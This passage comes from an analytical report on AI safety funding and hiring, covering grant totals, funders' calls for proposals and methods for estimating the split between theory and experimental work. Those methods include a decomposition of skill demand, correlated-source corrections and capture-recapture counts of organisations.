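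The 2024 figures are also poor evidence of a move from mathematics to engineering. Funding for benchmarks displaced funding for areas such as interpretability and robustness, where most people also work with real models. The analyst's broader groupings could confuse the comparison further, because they put evaluations and forecasting together in a group separate from "Empirical". Anyone comparing only the Empirical and Theory groups would leave out two-thirds of the money, most of it for testing models.

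### Calls for proposals

A call for proposals shows demand more directly than a list of grants, because the funder has to describe what it wants before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas and planned spending of roughly $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and marked three others as having a high bar.

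| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In adversarial machine learning, one team tries to make a model obey a set of safety rules and another looks for inputs that make it break them. Like most of the work on the list, this requires experiments on language models. The two high-bar areas in the last row are conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. They are the closest on the list to what the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were doing in 2014. Open Philanthropy would still fund them, but it advised applicants who could work in another area to do so.

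Open Philanthropy gave mathematics higher priority than philosophy. One of its favourite areas was estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour. If a model does something terrible once in a billion runs, a million test runs will almost certainly miss it, so researchers try to calculate the probability from the structure of the model's internal activity. Theoretical work on why training produces some kinds of model more readily than others was neither starred as a favourite nor held to a high bar. Open Philanthropy also wrote that safety methods for superhuman systems would probably need a more principled theory, and that it didn't expect the remaining problems to be straightforward engineering.

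Open Philanthropy said that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and didn't rank them by importance. It also had a separate call open for capability evaluations, which helps explain why they take up so little of the list a few months after they dominated the grants. Another call covered governance, and a listing for Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* includes software engineering and information security among the relevant skills. An analyst who used only the technical call would miss that demand for engineers.

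A call for proposals shows what work a funder hoped to support, but the grants also depend on who applies. Open Philanthropy (2025) described the $40 million round as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding.

Other funders had different priorities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropists. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers 11 awards worth over $5 million, from calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, none of them close to agent foundations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists a few funders seeking theoretical work. ILIAD supports foundational alignment research, and the Corrigibility Research Fund, whose first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, pays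 for work on AI systems that accept correction. A count of open calls would give that round the same weight as Open Philanthropy's $40 million call.

### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund counted $409 million in 232 public grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. An earlier count was about $400 million in 226 grants. By either count, funding appears to have grown roughly fifteenfold from the $28 million recorded for 2024.

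The comparison between $28 million and $409 million is wrong because the two totals cover different things. The $28 million was for technical safety alone, and came from an incomplete list for an unfinished year. The $409 million is everything in two of Coefficient Giving's funds, with $324.3 million in a fund that includes governance and $85 million in one for global catastrophic risks, a subject wider than AI. Coefficient Giving's own figures are much better evidence of growth because they use the same scope for both years. By those figures, commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

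The public records keep changing. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the smaller fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, which Manifund attributes to Coefficient Giving changing the dates or categories of some grants. Someone who sorted the grants in September and again in October could therefore find a different composition for 2025 only because the records had changed.

The records for 2026 are even less complete. At the start of November, the two public lists totalled about $287 million for the year, while Coefficient Giving said it had committed $352 million in August alone. The lists left out at least three large grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

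Two of the grants missing from the public list for 2026 are directly relevant to the usual account. One is for Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The other is for Resolution, which does theory as well as experiments. Its $160 million is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. Anyone who categorizes only the listed grants will miss the year's clearest evidence that a major funder wants mathematicians.

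Other funders were growing too. Manifund expected the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, Longview Philanthropy $200 million, and Macroscopic and Astralis about $100 million each. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money would fall from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives to another that makes its own grants. Still, they suggest that Coefficient Giving's categories will cover less of the field than they used to. By early November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, which include its work on model safety, so outsiders could not categorize them.

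Lists of philanthropic grants often omit government money. The UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had £27 million in total funding. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so adding their contributions to the project's own grants would count some of the money twice.

### How one grant can change a year

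Suppose a funder gives $5 million a year for theory and $15 million a year for experiments. In the second year, it also gives a new theory institute $40 million to spend evenly over four years.

| Year | New theory grants | New experimental grants | Theory's share by date of award | Theory's share with the large grant spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | $15 million | 25% | 25% |
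| 2 | $45 million | $15 million | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | $5 million | $15 million | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | $5 million | $15 million | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | $5 million | $15 million | 25% | 50% |

The institute spends $10 million in each of years two through five, and half of it goes to theory every year. If grants are counted by date of award, theory's share seems to triple and then fall to zero a year later. Grant databases normally give the date of award, so the analyst has to find each grant's length and spread the money over that period by hand.

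Resolution's grant could have a similar effect on real data. It would be about 16% of the total in a year with $1 billion in grants, and if Coefficient Giving added it to the public lists as they stood in November, it would make up more than a third of their total value. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the money depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. It also plans to pass a small part on to other researchers. An analyst would have to decide whether to enter $108 million or $160 million, and whether to classify the grant as theory. Resolution is recruiting theorists, experimentalists and engineers, and wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work, so neither "theory" nor "empirical" fits the whole grant.

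### From dollars to people

Even a perfect classification by research area would give shares of money, and different kinds of work need different amounts of money per person. If a grant of *G* dollars lasts *T* years, the number of full-time staff it supports is

staff = *p* × *G* / (*T* × *c*),

where *p* is the share of the grant spent on wages and *c* is one person's yearly wage.

The share of spending that goes to wages varies a great deal between organisations. An estimate based on tax returns put MIRI's total spending at 1.6 times its wages and Redwood Research's at 3.3 times, so wages were about 63% of MIRI's costs and 30% of Redwood's. The rest includes offices, payroll taxes and benefits as well as computing. If two organisations with those proportions each received $12 million over three years and paid everyone $150,000 a year, the one like MIRI could employ about 17 people and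 the one like Redwood about eight. Theorists at the organisation like MIRI would then make up two-thirds of the combined staff with half the money. Two organisations are too few to give a general rate for converting dollars to staff, but the example shows how counting dollars can exaggerate the number of people doing experiments.

Published rates for converting money to people also vary widely. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* says that $1 million pays for roughly 10 person-years when spent on small grants for career changes and independent research, the kind the Long-Term Future Fund used to make. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 would pay for about 3,500 person-years, three times the workforce McAleese counted that September. The rate clearly doesn't apply to large organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expects a new grant-maker's first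 year of grants to support "dozens or hundreds of people" full-time. Spending $30 million would work out to $100,000 per person if it supported 300 people for a year, or $600,000 if it supported 50.

Costs per person can also rise over time. Coefficient Giving has encouraged organisations to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, so its grants could double without doubling the number of people they support. Some donations pay no wages. In October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Counting this as a grant would greatly increase experimental work's share of the money without adding any researchers.

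AI companies pay for most of their own safety research, and grant lists leave that spending out. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost an estimated $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million), according to a rough model from around 2023. By comparison, the October 2024 analyst found $43.4 million in Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2023, excluding evaluations. As with McAleese's headcount, leaving out company staff makes the workforce look more theoretical than it is. Treating dollars as people makes the remaining organisations look less theoretical than they are, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

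## Combining the sources

Grant records count dollars, conference proceedings count papers and headcounts count people, so averaging their figures for theory's share would be meaningless. Before comparing the sources, an analyst has to match their labels to one list of areas and then work out which skills the jobs in each area need.

### One list of areas

The table below uses four broad areas. A finer list would suit most sources better, but MATS has combined interpretability, evaluations and control into a single track since summer 2026, so its later cohorts would not fit. A dash means the source has no label for that area.

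| Source | Theory | Experiments on models | Security | Governance | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's headcount, 2025 | Agent foundations; theoretical research | Interpretability; evaluations; LLM safety; reinforcement learning safety; control | AI security | The separate non-technical list | Miscellaneous; multi-agent alignment |
| *Methodology*, agendas for 2025 | Theory | Black-box; white-box; evaluations | Mostly left out | Left out | Multi-agent work |
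| 80,000 Hours job board | – | – | Information security | Policy | Research; software engineering; operations; management |
| MATS tracks, summer 2025 | – | Interpretability; evaluations; oversight and control | Security | Governance and strategy | Agency |
| MATS tracks, autumn 2026 | Theory | Empirical | Systems security | Policy and governance; strategy and forecasting | Biosecurity; founding and field-building |
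| MATS Research interviews | – | – | – | Policy and governance roles | Connectors; Iterators; Amplifiers |
| Kirchner and colleagues' clusters, to 2022 | Alignment foundations | Tool alignment; agent alignment | – | AI governance | Value alignment |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call, 2025 | Trust from first principles | Adversarial machine learning; sophisticated misbehaviour; model transparency | – | A separate call | Other approaches |

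"Miscellaneous" is the easiest of the unclear labels to fix, because McAleese names every organisation under it and someone could re-sort them one by one. Until someone does, theory's share of the headcount can only be given as a range. Agent foundations and the Alignment Research Center make up 12 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 2%. If everyone under "miscellaneous" were also a theorist, the share would be 33%. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, but the label alone is not enough to confirm this.

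The job board's "research" tag covers theorists, experimenters and policy researchers, so the only remedy is to read the adverts.

"Empirical" has a different problem, because it names a way of working. MATS says it wants fellows for that track "whose primary tool is ML engineering", which makes the track easy to place in the table but awkward to use in later analysis. If an analyst defines experimental work as work that uses ML engineering, every experimental job needs ML engineering by definition, and the analyst can never discover that those jobs have started to need more of it.

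Labels can also differ between two documents about the same cohort. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advert for the programme, lists a track in compute governance, while MATS's admissions records list it as compute infrastructure. A researcher using the advert would count those fellows under governance, but one using the records would probably count them under engineering.

Some entries belong to more than one area. Arb Research lets a person or a paper appear under several agendas, and many job adverts have two tags. Dividing each entry equally between its areas makes the shares add up to 100%. Equal division is only a convention, so an analyst should check whether the conclusions hold under a different one.

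### Splitting a change in skill demand

Suppose someone has sorted all the jobs into areas. Let *w* be an area's share of all jobs, and let *s* be the share of that area's jobs that need ML engineering. The share of all jobs that need it is then

*S* = Σ *w* × *s*,

where Σ means adding up over the areas. *S* can rise because jobs shift towards areas that already need a lot of ML engineering, or because jobs within an area start to need more. The following formula separates the two:

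change in *S* = Σ (change in *w*) × (mean *s*) + Σ (mean *w*) × (change in *s*).

Each mean averages the earlier and later values. In this invented example, theory shrinks while both kinds of work require more ML engineering over time.

| | Share of jobs, early | Share of jobs, late | Need for ML engineering, early | Need for ML engineering, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 60% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
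| Experimental work | 40% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 |

At the start, *S* is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. At the end, it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905, a rise of 0.425.

- Changed mix: −0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.925 = 0.2875
- Changed needs within areas: 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.1375

So about two-thirds of the rise comes from the changed mix of jobs and one-third from changed requirements within each type of job. The difference matters to a mathematics student. A change in the mix alone would make theory jobs scarcer, though most would still not require ML engineering, whereas a change in requirements alone would leave the number of theory jobs the same but make more of them require it.

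The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955, and economists now apply it to job adverts. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, use a version with three terms. They multiply each change by the starting value of the other quantity and put the remainder into an interaction term. In the invented case, this gives 0.35 for the mix, 0.20 for needs and −0.125 for the interaction. The interaction is negative because the need for ML engineering rose most in the area that was shrinking. The formula with means splits the −0.125 equally between the other two terms.

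The share of the rise explained by the changed mix depends on the version used. It is 68% with means and 82% with starting values. Wang and colleagues report each term as a share of the terms' total absolute size, which would put the changed mix at 52%. Anyone who publishes such a percentage for AI safety should therefore publish the formula with it.

Two recent studies show how much the answer can also depend on the categories used. Both measure how far generative AI could do or speed up the work described in job adverts, rather than the need for ML engineering, but the arithmetic is the same. Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million US postings and grouped them by occupation, industry and seniority. From the third quarter of 2023, the changed mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the change in this measure, changed content within jobs for 39.5% and the interaction between the two for 8.5%. Chen,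 Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, studied 752.6 million Chinese adverts and found almost no systematic removal of AI-exposed tasks from the occupations that employers kept advertising. Exposed tasks became less common because employers advertised fewer of the occupations that contained them.

The results may differ because China and the US differ, or because the studies used different methods. Chen and colleagues measured tasks in 697 broad groups, and they say their method can't detect changes within a group. The US study had a language model rate the tasks separately for each posting.

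The same thing could happen with research areas. Suppose half of all experimental jobs are in a kind of work where 80% need ML engineering, and the other half are in a kind where all of them do. If the second kind grows to three-quarters of experimental jobs, the share that need ML engineering rises from 0.9 to 0.95, as in the invented case. No job's requirements would have changed, but an analyst who used one "experimental" category instead of two would call this change in mix a change in needs.

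Skipping the split altogether is worse, because the average alone can give the wrong direction of change within occupations. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average AI exposure of advertised work fell by 0.012 between late 2023 and early 2026, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each occupation's weight had stayed at its late-2023 level, the average would have risen by 0.012.

Another difficulty is that some areas of AI safety, such as LLM safety, didn't exist in 2014 and so have no early value of *s*. Wang and colleagues drop any group of jobs that is missing from either of the periods they compare. This hardly affects their totals, but doing the same for AI safety would remove much of the present field. Comparisons with 2014 therefore have to use broad areas, such as theory and experimental work, even though these hide the most detail.

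### Where the numbers would come from

The adverts on the 80,000 Hours board could supply both *w* and *s* from March 2023 to March 2026, but someone would have to read each advert, assign it to an area and record whether the job needs ML engineering. Nobody has published such a classification.

The other sources supply at most one of *w* and *s*. MATS's streams give a version of *w* for training places. Its 2026 admissions data show which applicants mentors preferred, and this is related to *s* but isn't a share of jobs. McAleese's 2025 table gives *w* for people already in the field. Combining it with *s* from new job adverts would mix a stock with a flow, so the result would describe neither the workforce nor the demand for new staff.

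There are no field-wide figures for *w* or *s* from 2014 to early 2023. McAleese's backcast fills in some early shares by rule. A few employers' old job adverts survive, so one could estimate *s* for MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute alone. Most of the claimed shift falls within those nine years, so any percentage split of the whole change from 2014 to 2026 would currently be made up.

### Why agreement between sources is weaker than it looks

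The people who produce headcounts, adverts and papers share data, staff and money, so they can also share mistakes. If all three sources show theory's share to be small, they may not be three separate confirmations.

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave McAleese data on AI safety organisations for the 2025 headcount. Later that year, Kidd guided and helped edit MATS Research's hiring study, for which MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. An organisation that MATS didn't know about could easily be missing from both. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours wrote up the 2025 employer survey and then supplied the job-board data for the 2026 analysis of adverts. Weronika Zurek wrote both that analysis and the 2026 review of hiring needs.

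Arb Research's review and a count of Alignment Forum posts use some of the same data. According to *Methodology*, Arb Research collected every Forum post from the period, along with all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. The two would therefore agree to some extent regardless of what the rest of the field was doing.

Most of these projects also depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb Research's 2025 review and is one of three donors that MATS Research thanks for making its programmes and hiring study possible. 80,000 Hours discloses on its job board's *Coefficient Giving* page that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. One funding decision can therefore show up in several sources. If Coefficient Giving decides to fund more evaluations, the organisations it supports hire evaluators, advertise for more, offer to mentor fellows and publish papers. Four sources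 then correctly show growth in evaluations, but they all reflect one funder's choice rather than four groups independently deciding that they want evaluators. None of this suggests that anyone adjusted their figures to please a donor.

80,000 Hours creates a narrower version of the problem because its career advice and the jobs it chooses to list can change together, as they may have done for policy jobs. However, it warns readers that the number of roles it lists in a problem area doesn't indicate how important it thinks the area is.

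A formula gives a feel for the loss. If *k* sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, together they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent sources. With six sources and a correlation of 0.5, that is 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. Adding more sources of the same kind could never bring it above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety data, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But one source from outside this circle, such as a survey of university departments, could well be worth more than several additions from within it.

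### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap between two lists of organisations gives some idea of how many organisations are on neither. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose one list has 70 organisations, another has 80, and 56 are on both. The second list contains 56 of the first list's 70, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all organisations, its 80 entries imply a total of 100. In general,

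*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of organisations on both. Here that is 70 × 80 / 56 = 100. The two lists name 94 different organisations between them, so they would have missed only six.

The method assumes that being on one list makes an organisation no more likely to be on the other. That would be false if one compiler had seen the other's list. For example, there might really be 130 organisations. The second compiler might find 52 of them independently, including 28 that are on the first list, and then copy another 28 names from that list. The second list would then have 80 entries, 56 of them shared, as before. The formula would still give 100, but the lists would have missed 36 organisations instead of six. The error would not show in the usual 95% confidence interval, which would run from about 94 to 106. Without the copied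 names, the formula gives the correct total, 70 × 52 / 28 = 130.

Epidemiologists know this problem well, because they use the method to estimate how many cases are missing from medical registers. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls people "precaptured" when one source refers them directly to another, and shows that such referrals can seriously bias the standard models. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes the same problem in Norway's workplace statistics. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard as well, and reports it as work-related. The registers then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

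Two lists can be dependent even if their compilers worked separately. Suppose there are 50 famous organisations and 100 obscure ones. Each compiler lists all the famous ones and 20 of the obscure ones, with four obscure ones appearing on both lists. Each list then has 70 entries, 54 of them shared, and the formula gives 70 × 70 / 54 ≈ 91 organisations instead of 150. Applying it to the obscure ones separately gives 20 × 20 / 4 = 100, which is correct. In AI safety, the obscure organisations are probably small university groups and Chinese institutes. One reader of McAleese's count pointed out that it was missing many Chinese groups.

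An analyst could pair McAleese's list with a landscape review that Michael Dickens wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The review identifies 77 organisations in 34 areas and covers policy as well as technical work, so the analyst would first have to cut both lists down to the same kinds of organisation and the same date. A third list would help to test for dependence between the lists, which can't be detected with only two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, strongly recommends using at least three lists, although only one of the studies it covers did so. Without a third list, it would be safest to treat the result as a minimum. The result would also count organisations rather than people, and the organisations missing from the lists are probably small.

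### A yearly measurement

A small team could measure skill demand directly each year. The closest model in other fields is the system Chen and colleagues built for Chinese job adverts. They searched every advert from 2022 onwards for a fixed vocabulary of tasks and requirements. If they revise the vocabulary, they plan to search all the adverts again and keep the old version so that earlier results can still be checked. The number of adverts they collected grew from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because coverage improved. They therefore make comparisons over time using shares within each recruitment platform, or only platforms with steady coverage, and never raw counts.

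O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, illustrates the problems that arise without such rules. It re-surveys occupations on a rolling cycle of about five years, so yearly changes are hard to see. Its list of occupations also changed in 2018. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) therefore restricts most of its analysis of changing skills to 2010–2017, because later differences might only reflect occupations being merged or split.

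For AI safety, the team would start with a fixed roster of perhaps 60 employers, including AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and university groups. On four set dates each year, it would save every safety vacancy those employers had open, including ones that a job board would leave out. The data would then not depend on a job board's judgement about which vacancies to list, but a fixed roster misses new employers. One drawn up in 2022 would have missed METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and with them much of the growth in evaluations. The team should therefore publish a second series, with a roster that it updates each year by a written rule. The difference between the two series would show how much of any shift came from new employers.

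The rules for classifying job adverts should cover each job's area, duties and requirements, with separate entries for proof-based mathematics, philosophy, ML engineering, software engineering, security and policy. A job would count as needing ML engineering if the person will train, modify or test models in code, whether or not the employer lists it as a requirement. Directing AI agents needs its own entry, since agents now do much of the programming. The number of positions should also be recorded, because one advert can lead to five hires.

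Two people would code each advert independently, without seeing its date, so that a belief in the usual account couldn't influence them. A simple percentage of agreement isn't enough for rare skills. Suppose each coder marks 10% of adverts as needing proofs, and they agree on 85% of all the adverts. That sounds good, but if they had marked adverts at random they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

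kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect. Those coders would need clearer rules before anyone relied on their figure for mathematics.

If the team drew 300 adverts at random from each year and two coders spent ten minutes each on every advert, the reading would take only 100 hours for each year's sample. With samples that size, a rise from 10% to 14% in the share of adverts asking for proofs could still be chance, but a rise to 20% almost certainly wouldn't be. A language model could code the remaining adverts, and the team could test its accuracy against the coders' answers for the 300. Chen and colleagues checked their system only against other models' answers, which they acknowledge shows consistency, not accuracy by human judgement.

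The same employers could fill in a short form once a year giving their FTEs in each area, splitting the time of anyone who works in two. Their answers would replace guesses from team pages and provide staffing totals to compare with the flow of job adverts. Some companies would probably refuse, so the team should report which employers answered and compare only those that answered in both years.

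Publishing the roster, the rules and both coders' original answers would let outsiders recalculate the results with different categories. After a first round in early 2027, the team wouldn't have to wait a year to make a comparison, because it could apply the same rules to the job board's adverts back to March 2023. Those older adverts would reflect 80,000 Hours' choices about which jobs to list, so the team would also need to code the board's 2027 adverts and compare them with the full set of vacancies from the roster.
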